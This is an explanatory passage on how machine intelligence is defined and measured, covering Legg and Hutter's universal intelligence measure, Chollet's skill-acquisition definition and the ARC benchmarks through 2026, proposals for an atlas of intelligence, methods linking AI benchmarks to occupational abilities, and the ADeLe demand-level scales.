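An *agent* is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical *reward*, and the agent responds with an action. Like animal psychologists, Legg and Hutter used rewards so that the agent needn't understand instructions. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1, so no single environment can dominate the result. With this limit, the tester also doesn't have to decide how much an early reward is worth compared with a late one.

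The "wide range" covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including environments with random events. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter applied Occam's razor again and halved an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity. The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, K(μ) is an environment's Kolmogorov complexity and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. This is the weighted sum from task-oriented evaluation, but with every computable problem in M and with weights that come from a formula.

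A toy case with three environments shows how the measure works. The first two are adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. In the alternating game, the agent chooses up or down and earns 2^(−k) in round k if its choice differs from the previous one, so a perfect player earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 0.5. In the slide game, resting at the bottom of a playground slide earns 2^(−k−4) in round k. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the round after a climb earns 2^(−k). An agent that looks only one round ahead rests forever and earns about 0.06, while one that keeps climbing and sliding earns 0.33. The third environment is chess, with one point for a win.

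This example compares a chess program with a general learner. The chess program always wins at chess, but in each of the two small games it repeats a single action, up in one and rest in the other. The general learner makes one mistake in each small game, plays it perfectly from then on, and scores nothing at chess. The complexities in the table are invented and far too small, to keep the arithmetic simple.

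| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Slide game | 3 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Chess | 6 | 0.016 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total (Υ)** | | | **0.02** | **0.09** |

A plain average would favor the chess program, 0.35 to 0.15, but the weighted total favors the learner by a factor of about four because chess has so little weight. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how well past actions have worked and usually picks the best one, since even that learner can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

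"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" ranks several agents by their universal intelligence, Υ. A basic learner scores higher than an agent that acts at random. A version that remembers more of its history scores higher than the basic learner because it can solve the alternating game, and a version that also plans two rewards ahead scores higher again because it can solve the slide game. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI ranks highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI has the highest possible Υ by construction, but no computer can run it.

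Legg and Hutter could not say where people belong on this scale. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms.

### From definition to test

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a working test, which they called the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*. They avoided calculating complexity by generating environments at random. A program written by flipping coins is half as likely to turn up for every extra bit of length, so short programs appear more often in the right proportion. The estimate is then the agent's average reward over N sampled environments:

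Υ̂(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th sampled program and V̂ is the reward the agent actually collected there.

"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (Legg and Veness, 2011) used a reference machine that ran BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, plus an added instruction for random events. Legg and Veness discarded programs that used more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removed most of those that would never stop. They also ran each program twice, once with all its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scored about zero.

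Legg and Veness tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. When the agents had 100,000 rounds to learn, they ranked as expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation of AIXI. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first. The results did not materially change when the environments had a different number of symbols available or reported rewards and observations in a different order.

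This shows that the definition can be approximated and that it ranks simple learning programs in the order the designers expected. But no people took the test, so the experiment couldn't answer Legg and Hutter's question about people.

A year earlier, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed an *anytime universal test*, meant to work for people, animals and machines. It begins with very simple environments and makes them more complex, or speeds up the interaction, when the subject does well. An examiner can stop it at any time and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The score depends on how complex and fast an environment the subject can cope with, whereas Legg and Hutter's Υ averages over all environments.

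*On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a trial of a prototype test on people and learning programs. Both did the same exercises, but people saw a graphical display. Legg and Veness report that the environments had three, six or nine states, that the rewards moved along a fixed random path, and that people did no better than basic Q-learning.

A test that can't distinguish an adult from a few lines of code is probably flawed, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They list several possible reasons, including that it did not adapt to the subject as the original design required, that its patterns were too simple, and that it involved no social behavior. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

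These explanations are plausible, but the theory was meant to avoid using human performance as a standard, and the researchers judged the prototype by whether people won. Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score especially well. Ruling out that interpretation of the results would require an independent reason to think the environments unsuitable. Their narrowness is a good reason, because Υ covers far more than nine-state mazes.

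### Universal psychometrics

The prototype was part of a larger program that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call *universal psychometrics*, the measurement of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, including animals, machines, groups, and people working with computers. Its central distinction is between the *task*, an abstract information-processing problem that must be identical for every subject, and the *interface*, the way a particular subject receives the problem and responds to it.

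Dowe and Hernández-Orallo begin with Stephen Hawking, who relied on a speech generator. He would have scored poorly on a conventional, timed intelligence test because the interface was slow. They also mention people with locked-in syndrome whose doctors believed they were unconscious until someone found a way for them to answer, such as blinking.

A fair interface may translate information about the task but may not add or hide any. Many different interfaces meet this condition. For example, the prototype's exercises could appear as a string of characters or as a picture. Both contain the same information, but Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect people to do much better with the picture. Their usual remedy is to look for the interface that works best for each subject without adding anything to the task. Nobody can be sure of having found it, so a low score can mean either a weak subject or a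 bad interface.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to Legg and Hutter's measure is that nobody can calculate it, because it depends on K, which is uncomputable. They reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check this completely, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition, a regular sequence constructed to pass them would count as random. The reply works for the definition, but any practical version requires decisions about time limits, languages and sampling, which bring back some of the human judgment that the definition was supposed to remove.

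The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. In the toy case, a different machine with the rules of chess built in might give chess a complexity of 1 bit, the alternating game 4 and the slide game 5. The chess program's total would then rise to 0.50 and the learner's would fall to 0.02, reversing their order. Switching machines is guaranteed to change complexities by only a limited amount, but each additional bit halves a game's weight. Legg and Veness give less extreme examples. A machine resembling the list-based programming language Lisp would favor agents that handle lists well, while one resembling the logic language Prolog would favor agents that are good with logical rules.

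Legg and Hutter reply that a very capable agent would score well on any simple reference machine, and suggest restricting the choice to simple ones. They admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. Legg and Veness treat their sensible ranking of agents as mild support for this reply, because BF was the first and only machine they tried. Their test covered only that machine and six agents, three of which were versions of Q-learning.

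Another objection is that many environments are uninformative. Some give the same reward whatever the agent does, and the shortest programs, which have the most weight, tend to be the dullest. Legg and Veness found programs of fewer than five symbols not very interesting and many programs of 30 symbols incomprehensible. Environments with a constant reward add the same amount to every agent's Υ, so they don't affect the ranking, but they take up testing time. Legg and Veness cancelled out these constant rewards by also running each program with its rewards reversed. They also sampled more from the programs that produced the most variation in reward, which cut the share of environments with ten or fewer symbols from almost 40% to 20%. The anytime test uses only environments that can discriminate between subjects.

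Υ also ignores speed. A program that takes a thousand years to choose each move gets the same score as one that chooses the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency a goal of AI research, not part of the meaning of intelligence, and note that Υ does give higher scores to agents that learn from little data. Leaving efficiency out seems right for the everyday meaning of the word, but anyone tracking progress needs to know whether a gain took a thousand times the computing. Levin's Kt penalizes running time, and the anytime test adapts the speed of the interaction to the subject, so the measures closest to Υ can include speed and keep the rest of the theory.

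*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights given to those environments. Hernández-Orallo argues that if physical laws, processes and living creatures generate the problems that agents face, then patternless problems should be less likely than patterned ones. This supports giving less weight to random environments, but it doesn't establish that the weight should halve with each additional bit of complexity. A hospital or an office may also contain plenty of complicated problems that matter more than simple ones.

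Brundage's objection starts from that gap between simplicity and importance. Economic value doesn't require generality over all computable environments, so a system with a modest Υ could transform an economy, and progress on Υ could have little practical effect. Defenders can answer that Υ was meant to define intelligence, not to forecast economic impact. Legg and Veness also describe a reference machine that closely resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely as it is in reality. This would bring Υ much closer to what Brundage wanted. But somebody would have to build the simulated world, which would mean choosing tasks and weights, as every other benchmark requires.

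### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter's measure does not account for how an agent came to succeed. If designers gave an agent a stored strategy for each of the thousand simplest environments, it would collect rewards from the first round. Despite having learned nothing, this agent could outscore one that had to work out its own strategies.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) based a new definition of intelligence on the argument that skill at a task depends heavily on built-in knowledge and practice. Developers who can supply unlimited amounts of either can produce as much skill as they like, so a high score on one task doesn't show how well a system would perform on other tasks.

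A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could have used the same ability to learn other things, whereas engineers can build the skill directly into a chess program. Chollet uses this difference to explain the AI effect. Like Hernández-Orallo, Chollet credits the intelligence behind such a program to its engineers, and thinks that people who see it in the program are confusing a process with its product. On this view, the only skill that can demonstrate intelligence is the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

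Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Simplified to a single course of training for each task, the formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · GD / (P + E) ]

The average covers the tasks in a chosen scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill the system must reach, and ω is a weight that reflects the task's value and puts different tasks on a common scale. GD is the *generalization difficulty*, or how much of the solution goes beyond what the training supplies. P is the system's *priors*, the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and E is its *experience*, the relevant information it gained from practice. The full version adds up the results over all courses of training that could lead to the required skill, each weighted by its probability.

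Suppose two systems reach the same level on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and that ω and θ are both 1. An ordinary benchmark would score them equally. The first system started with little relevant knowledge (P = 0.1) and needed little practice (E = 0.15), so under this definition it scores 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The developers of the second built in most of the solution (P = 0.6) and trained it heavily (E = 0.4), so it scores 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

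Chollet measures generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) by the lengths of programs. Priors, for example, are the share of the shortest solution program that the system's initial state already accounts for. The definition therefore depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which cannot be computed in general. Applying it to a neural network trained on much of the internet would also require finding out how much of that training was relevant to each task.

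Chollet deliberately gave up Legg and Hutter's universality. The scope of his definition can be any set of tasks, and because he was interested in human-like intelligence, humans again provide the standard. He cites both Legg and Hutter's work and Hernández-Orallo's survey, laments that AI researchers had largely ignored the recommendations of both, and thanks Hernández-Orallo for comments on a draft.

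### The design of ARC

Chollet published a benchmark alongside his definition of intelligence, the *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, one before and one after a change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each pair might show an outline whose inside turns yellow, and the new grid might contain three outlines of different shapes.

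The design limits priors and experience, which the formula counts against a system. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only *core knowledge*, such as recognizing objects, counting and basic geometry, which Chollet tried to match to what people have innately. This gives people and machines roughly the same relevant priors. Each puzzle comes with only a handful of demonstrations, which limits experience, and the puzzles have different rules, so memorizing the answer to one shouldn't solve the next. To deter developers from preparing for specific puzzles, some sets are hidden, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports the best scores only on those.

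People do well on ARC. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved, of the two to ten who tried each one. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by people, though an average person might not score 100%.

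A system's score on these two versions is still the share of puzzles it solves, and doesn't measure P or E. Developers can't see the hidden puzzles, but they can write software specifically for ARC or train on as many similar puzzles as they can generate. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that had a language model write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, fixed its errors and combined several attempts. When a critic objected that this might not transfer to practical uses, the company replied that its puzzle solver was specialized but the system behind it was general. Under Chollet's definition, the score alone isn't enough to settle that dispute.

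### ARC in late 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly, as they have on other benchmarks. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), results announced on December 4, 2026 showed Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model reaching 91.25% and four teams passing the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. All the winning entries can run offline, so they didn't depend on the largest commercial models. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. If that score carried over to the hidden puzzles, it would have beaten every 2025 entry.

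ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is closer to Chollet's formula. As *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes it, the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to experiment, which addresses Legg and Hutter's complaint about passive tests. The score compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means that the system completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Since each action supplies experience (E), the score penalizes E, but only the experience gained during the test.

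Scores rose very quickly over the year. The results below are for ARC-AGI-3, and the last column shows runs with software that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard software | Software that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
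| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last two columns raise a question about interfaces that had already come up in universal psychometrics. The standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, which treats all the models alike. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Preserving a model's own reasoning looks like a fair interface by Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule, because it adds no information about the game. Zeng and colleagues' software is harder to judge. It makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, test them against what has happened so far, and plan with them. It reached 99% on the public games without any change to the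 models. The software contains no information about any particular game, but it does contain a method for working games out, which in Chollet's terms is a prior supplied by its developers.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. This is much stronger evidence of efficient learning than a high score at chess, because the games were hidden and the result counts the steps the model took to learn them. Developers could still have trained the model on large numbers of similar games beforehand, and the action count wouldn't show it.

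The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in early 2027. It will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, since the existing versions no longer leave much room to measure how well systems apply known ones.

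## Atlases linking benchmarks to cognitive abilities

Each measure described so far uses its own scale. An ARC-AGI-3 score or a METR time horizon doesn't help much in comparing a model with a crow, or with a 2015 program that could only recognize images. At a conference in Leeds in November 2017, Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed collecting such comparisons in an *atlas of intelligence*. Their paper, published in 2018, had sixteen authors from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and robotics.

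### The proposal

The atlas would have three parts:

- an inventory of cognitive systems, including humans, other animals, AI programs and groups of any of these
- a catalogue of behavioral tests, which users could combine into broader dimensions
- a store of results from running those tests on those systems.

Researchers from many fields would fill the atlas together. Anyone could then draw a map by choosing some systems and a few dimensions. For example, a biologist could plot crows, monkeys and language models by working memory and energy use, if someone had measured them.

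Bhatnagar and colleagues argued that informal comparisons had become outdated or were too vague. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure for decades to come, but by 2017 the perception and action these jobs require looked easier to automate than abstract reasoning. People also described AI as approaching the intelligence of a rat without specifying which of the rat's abilities they meant. With an atlas, they could compare a rat's profile of abilities with that of a particular program.

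The requirements take the form of four lists:

| List | Number of entries | One of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations | 10 | Encourage tests that work across species and machines |
| Applications | 9 | Trace a history from extinct animals and old programs to the present |
| Dimensions | 8 | Let users combine behavior with physical traits |
| Kinds of system | 7 | Include people enhanced by technology |

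The list of kinds includes plants, swarms, corporations, societies and imaginary aliens. Because researchers disagree about which attributes of cognition matter most, the list of dimensions sets rules for how dimensions should work instead of naming abilities. Dimensions should rest on observations, with any theoretical assumptions made explicit, and users should be able to merge them, split them and invent new ones.

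Morgan's canon, a rule in animal psychology, forbids explaining an animal's behavior by a higher mental process when a lower one would be enough. Bhatnagar and colleagues also hoped that an atlas would help extend the rule to machines. It would be useful there because people readily credit a program that wins at chess with the abilities a human winner would need.

An atlas can compare a crow's result with a monkey's only if both tests measure the same thing. Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledged that few test batteries work across species, let alone for AI systems. The best attempt at a universal test was a prototype on which people did no better than basic Q-learning. The group hoped that an atlas would encourage better tests, but without those tests it would have been nearly empty.

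They also surveyed potential users in AI, animal cognition, psychology, philosophy and design. The responses were generally positive, but the researchers didn't use them to justify the project. They paid most attention to critical comments and looked for omissions, duplicates and features that nobody wanted. After some respondents asked about collective intelligence, the researchers added a diagram of two invented teams to the paper, with each member placed by IQ and social sensitivity. This was a sensible way to use the survey, which couldn't settle whether the atlas would succeed, because far more people would welcome a free reference work than would spend months entering data in it.

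### Figurative and measured maps

Bhatnagar and colleagues collected existing maps of minds and found two main types. A *figurative* map places systems by general knowledge and intuition. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan's 2016 map, for example, arranges many kinds of systems by how human-like and how conscious they are. A *measured* map uses test results. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to human children, chimpanzees and orangutans, so the three groups can be plotted by their skill with physical and social problems.

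Shanahan's map covers many kinds of mind but contains no data, while Herrmann's has good data on three species of ape. Bhatnagar and colleagues called this a trade-off between completeness and empirical grounding, and intended their atlas to avoid it. Most of the broad maps they found were figurative, from a sixteenth-century ladder of creatures to the physicist Max Tegmark's picture of human abilities as a landscape. The maps based on measurements were much narrower. One compared crows with monkeys on working memory, and another followed people's inductive reasoning and numerical ability as they aged.

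A map of minds can be based on data without measuring the minds themselves. In 2007, Heather Gray and colleagues asked people how much mind they ascribed to various beings, including robots and the dead, and reduced the answers to two dimensions, agency and experience. The resulting map measures people's opinions about minds, so a robot's position would change if a popular film changed how people felt about robots.

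Even measured maps can mislead through their choice of scale. AI researchers often report scores on Atari games relative to a human player, usually by the formula

normalized score = 100 × (system − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score of a program that presses buttons at random. Suppose the random program gets 200 points in a game, the human gets 1,200 and a learning program gets 2,200. The learning program's normalized score is 200%. The human's is 100%, and would be 100% in every other game too, because the formula divides the human's result by itself.

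Bhatnagar and colleagues called this a Ptolemaic model, after the astronomer who put the Earth at the center of the universe. It works for comparing programs, since it gives games with different point systems a common unit, but it can't show where people belong on the scale. If the testers had hired a better player who also scored 2,200, the program would have dropped from 200% to 100% without changing. The fixed line also doesn't show that human abilities vary and shift over time, as average IQ scores have in many countries. The charts' other axis may not apply to people at all. One chart plots scores by year of introduction, which humans don't have.

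This way of scoring is still common. ARC-AGI-3, for example, defines its human baseline as 100%. DeepMind's cognitive profiles avoid part of the problem by comparing a system with a sample of people, which shows how widely people differ.

### Forerunners

Several fields already had resources similar to one part of the atlas. Neuroscientists had the online Cognitive Atlas, which lists human mental functions and links them to the tasks used to study them. Machine learning researchers had OpenML, which stores datasets and experimental results that anyone can compare, but only for algorithms. Bhatnagar and colleagues found no repository focused on behavior that covered both natural and artificial systems.

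The closest forerunner within AI was a 2012 paper by Sam Adams and colleagues, "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence". It listed areas of competence that a human-level system would need, such as perception, memory, planning and social interaction. It also described scenarios that would test many of them together, including a preschool in which a machine would learn as young children do. Adams and colleagues were planning how to reach human-level AI, whereas an atlas also has to cover systems that are not heading toward that goal.

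### From benchmarks to occupations

Economists had a more practical reason to connect benchmarks with abilities. They wanted to know which jobs advances in AI would affect, and no benchmark tests a whole job. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, used abilities as a bridge. A December 2017 draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, sets out the steps:

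1. They took benchmark results from a collection by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which sorted them into 16 categories such as image recognition and translation. They put the results in each category on comparable scales and calculated a slope for its progress from the logarithm of the error rate. On a logarithmic scale, cutting errors from 20% to 10% counts as much as cutting them from 2% to 1%.
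2. They built a matrix that connects each category to the 52 abilities that O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses to describe jobs.
3. For each occupation, they weighted the progress in each ability by how important and how prevalent that ability is in the job, and added up the results.
4. They averaged the occupations' scores within each industry, weighted by how common each occupation is there.

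In symbols, the score of an occupation o is

impact(o) = Σ w(o, a) · m(a, c) · s(c)

where the sum runs over every ability a and category c. The slope of a category is s(c), the matrix entry m(a, c) records how far the category bears on the ability, and w(o, a) is the ability's weight in the job. The scores have no natural unit, so they can only rank occupations. They also don't indicate whether AI will replace the workers or help them.

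Airline pilots came out as the most affected, followed by physicists and surgeons. The least affected were people who work as models, then telemarketers. The result for telemarketers shows how much depends on the data in the first step. The method treated missing data as a lack of progress, giving seven of the 16 categories a slope of zero because the collection had little or no record of past progress in them. Those seven included writing computer programs and conversation, which is most of a telemarketer's work.

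Felten and colleagues checked the scores against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' plans to revise its official occupation descriptions, on the theory that AI would have changed the most affected jobs. Three of the ten most affected occupations were due for revision, compared with none of the ten least affected. Across all occupations the correlation was 0.0735, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. Official descriptions change for many reasons, so a strong correlation was unlikely, but the check gives the method very little support.

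Other economists found the measure useful anyway. *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019) developed it into a fuller index. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2022) extended it to 23 countries, and *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of hiring, used it as one of three measures of which tasks suit AI.

### Fourteen abilities

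Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and several economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a more detailed bridge. Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, introduced it, and Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, refined the economic side. It connects 59 work tasks, from lifting people to writing emails, to 14 cognitive abilities, and connects those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. The abilities are:

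- memory processes
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modeling and social interaction
- metacognition

Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold had drawn up this list in 2019 by merging the broad abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, the chapters of a handbook on animal cognition, the main areas of AI research and the competence areas from the 2012 landscape paper. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. They left out processing speed because they didn't consider it a proper ability.

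For each of 119 occupations, Tolan and colleagues calculated how heavily the work relies on each ability and scaled the weights to add up to 1. They multiplied each weight by the intensity of AI research on that ability and summed the products. The scaling matters when a job needs several abilities at once. To adapt their example with invented numbers, if visual processing has a research intensity of 0.3 and sensorimotor interaction 0.1, a worker who classifies offensive images relies entirely on visual processing and scores 0.3. A surgeon who relies equally on both abilities scores 0.2, because a machine needs more than visual processing to perform surgery.

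Tolan and colleagues measured how active research on each benchmark was, because progress comes in jumps that are hard to compare across benchmarks. This avoids the zero slopes that affected telemarketers, but it introduces a different error, since researchers can work hard on a problem for years without making progress. Tolan and colleagues accept that research intensity may be a poor guide to future progress. One of their main findings was that research was very intense on visual and auditory processing and on sensorimotor interaction, although the tasks that need these abilities take up comparatively little labor in advanced economies.

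### Judging which ability a benchmark needs

Both methods depend on somebody deciding which abilities a task or benchmark requires. Felten and colleagues asked a number of computer science PhD students, added their own best estimates, and called the resulting matrix "rudimentary". A single entry in such a matrix can double the measured effect on a job. For example, a job might rely on seeing fine detail for 80% of its weight and on understanding speech for 20%. With the paper's slopes for image recognition (0.230) and speech recognition (0.081), and each category connected only to the obvious ability, the job scores 0.20. If one annotator decides that real-time video games, with a slope of 0.271, also bear on seeing fine detail, the score rises to 0.42 without any change in benchmark results.

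Tolan and colleagues were more careful. Six annotators marked each ability that they considered "absolutely necessary" for a task, discussed the results, and marked everything again. A link counted if at least two of the six chose it. Their published sample of votes includes these tasks:

| Task | Chosen by 4 to 6 annotators | Chosen by 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying heavy loads | Sensorimotor interaction, navigation | Attention and search |
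| Calculating prices, costs or budgets | Quantitative and logical reasoning | None |
| Using advanced math or statistics | Attention and search, quantitative and logical reasoning | Memory, comprehension and expression |
| Resolving conflicts and negotiating | Comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, mind modeling, metacognition | Planning, quantitative and logical reasoning |
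| Instructing or teaching people | Memory, comprehension and expression, communication, mind modeling | None |

The annotators agreed on the main abilities each task requires but disagreed on marginal ones, which the low threshold included. A threshold of four votes would remove five of the 21 links in the sample. A job consisting only of negotiating would then rely on five abilities at 20% each, instead of seven at about 14%. Tolan and colleagues tested their results by shifting the votes up and down by one standard deviation, which covers this kind of disagreement.

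Shifting the votes doesn't detect mistakes that the annotators share, and their discussion between rounds made shared mistakes more likely. All six decided that advanced math requires attention and search, but none thought that calculating a budget does, though the usual mistake there is overlooking a cost.

The judgments are harder to defend for benchmarks than for work tasks. Annotators can use their experience of people to judge which abilities negotiating requires, but the abilities a benchmark requires depend on how a particular machine solves it. Tolan and colleagues reason that a program good at chess, Go or poker must have abilities in memory, learning and planning. Morgan's canon would support a simpler explanation, such as the sheer calculation behind Deep Blue's wins.

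A stronger check is whether the links predict model performance. If two benchmarks need the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Neither study of occupations tested its links this way.

### Partial atlases

Nobody appears to have built the complete atlas, but researchers have built parts of it, with animals and benchmarks largely covered by separate projects. *The Atlas of Intelligences*, by Boyle, Cooperrider and colleagues, reported a scoping study for a resource that would make research on diverse intelligences easier to navigate. Three of its five authors had worked on the 2018 proposal. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence* describes the project as covering humans to hagfish and bacteria to bee colonies. The project aims to collect and synthesize research, which is more achievable than storing comparable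 measurements of everything. The same center worked on measuring AI capabilities in a separate project, RECOG-AI, from 2021 to 2023.

The benchmark collection behind Tolan and colleagues' study went into the AI Collaboratory, an open online repository that grew out of the Joint Research Centre's work. Like the atlas, the repository catalogues tests and links them to abilities, but its subjects are AI systems.

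The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and manipulating objects. Each scale has five levels, and the top one corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, using evidence up to late 2024. These levels are much easier for policy-makers to understand than benchmark scores, but a five-level scale is coarse, and the first ratings are too old to describe current systems.

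### ADeLe's rated questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", the most thorough attempt to fix the link between benchmarks and abilities. ADeLe rates individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, and it rates how much of each ability a question demands instead of only whether the ability is needed. Hernández-Orallo and two others who wrote the atlas also worked on ADeLe, and its scales build on the atlas's 14 abilities.

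There are 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; judging one's own knowledge; modeling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
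| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to "5 or above" and three example questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket might be level 4 on modeling other minds and level 0 on quantitative reasoning.

*Atypicality* measures how unusual a question is, because a model may have seen a common question in training. *Volume* measures how long a question would take a competent person. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth number is the probability that a guess fails, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

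Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o rate every question on every scale, which gave 289,944 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with this consensus at 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales, with an average of 0.86. This good agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do, but people can misjudge what a question demands of a machine.

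The ratings revealed problems in the benchmarks. A set of civil service exam questions that is supposed to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score doesn't show that a model is weak at logic. Several benchmarks for reasoning about time contain only questions of similar, fairly low difficulty. Very few questions in the battery require modeling other minds. Earlier annotators had to record such links between benchmarks and abilities as a yes or no.

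### Ability profiles

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as in item response theory. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences.

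The main advantage is that the ability score doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If testers made 500 copies of each level-5 question, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, the score also stays the same when other models are added to the study.

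Comparing profiles can also explain a failure. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its third far exceeds the demand.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 language models. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics. They also did better at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modeling other minds, though that last result rests on only about 300 questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, applies the same approach to the dispute over whether AI can reason. The same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a demanding one, so findings that seem to contradict each other may both be correct for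 the difficulty levels tested.

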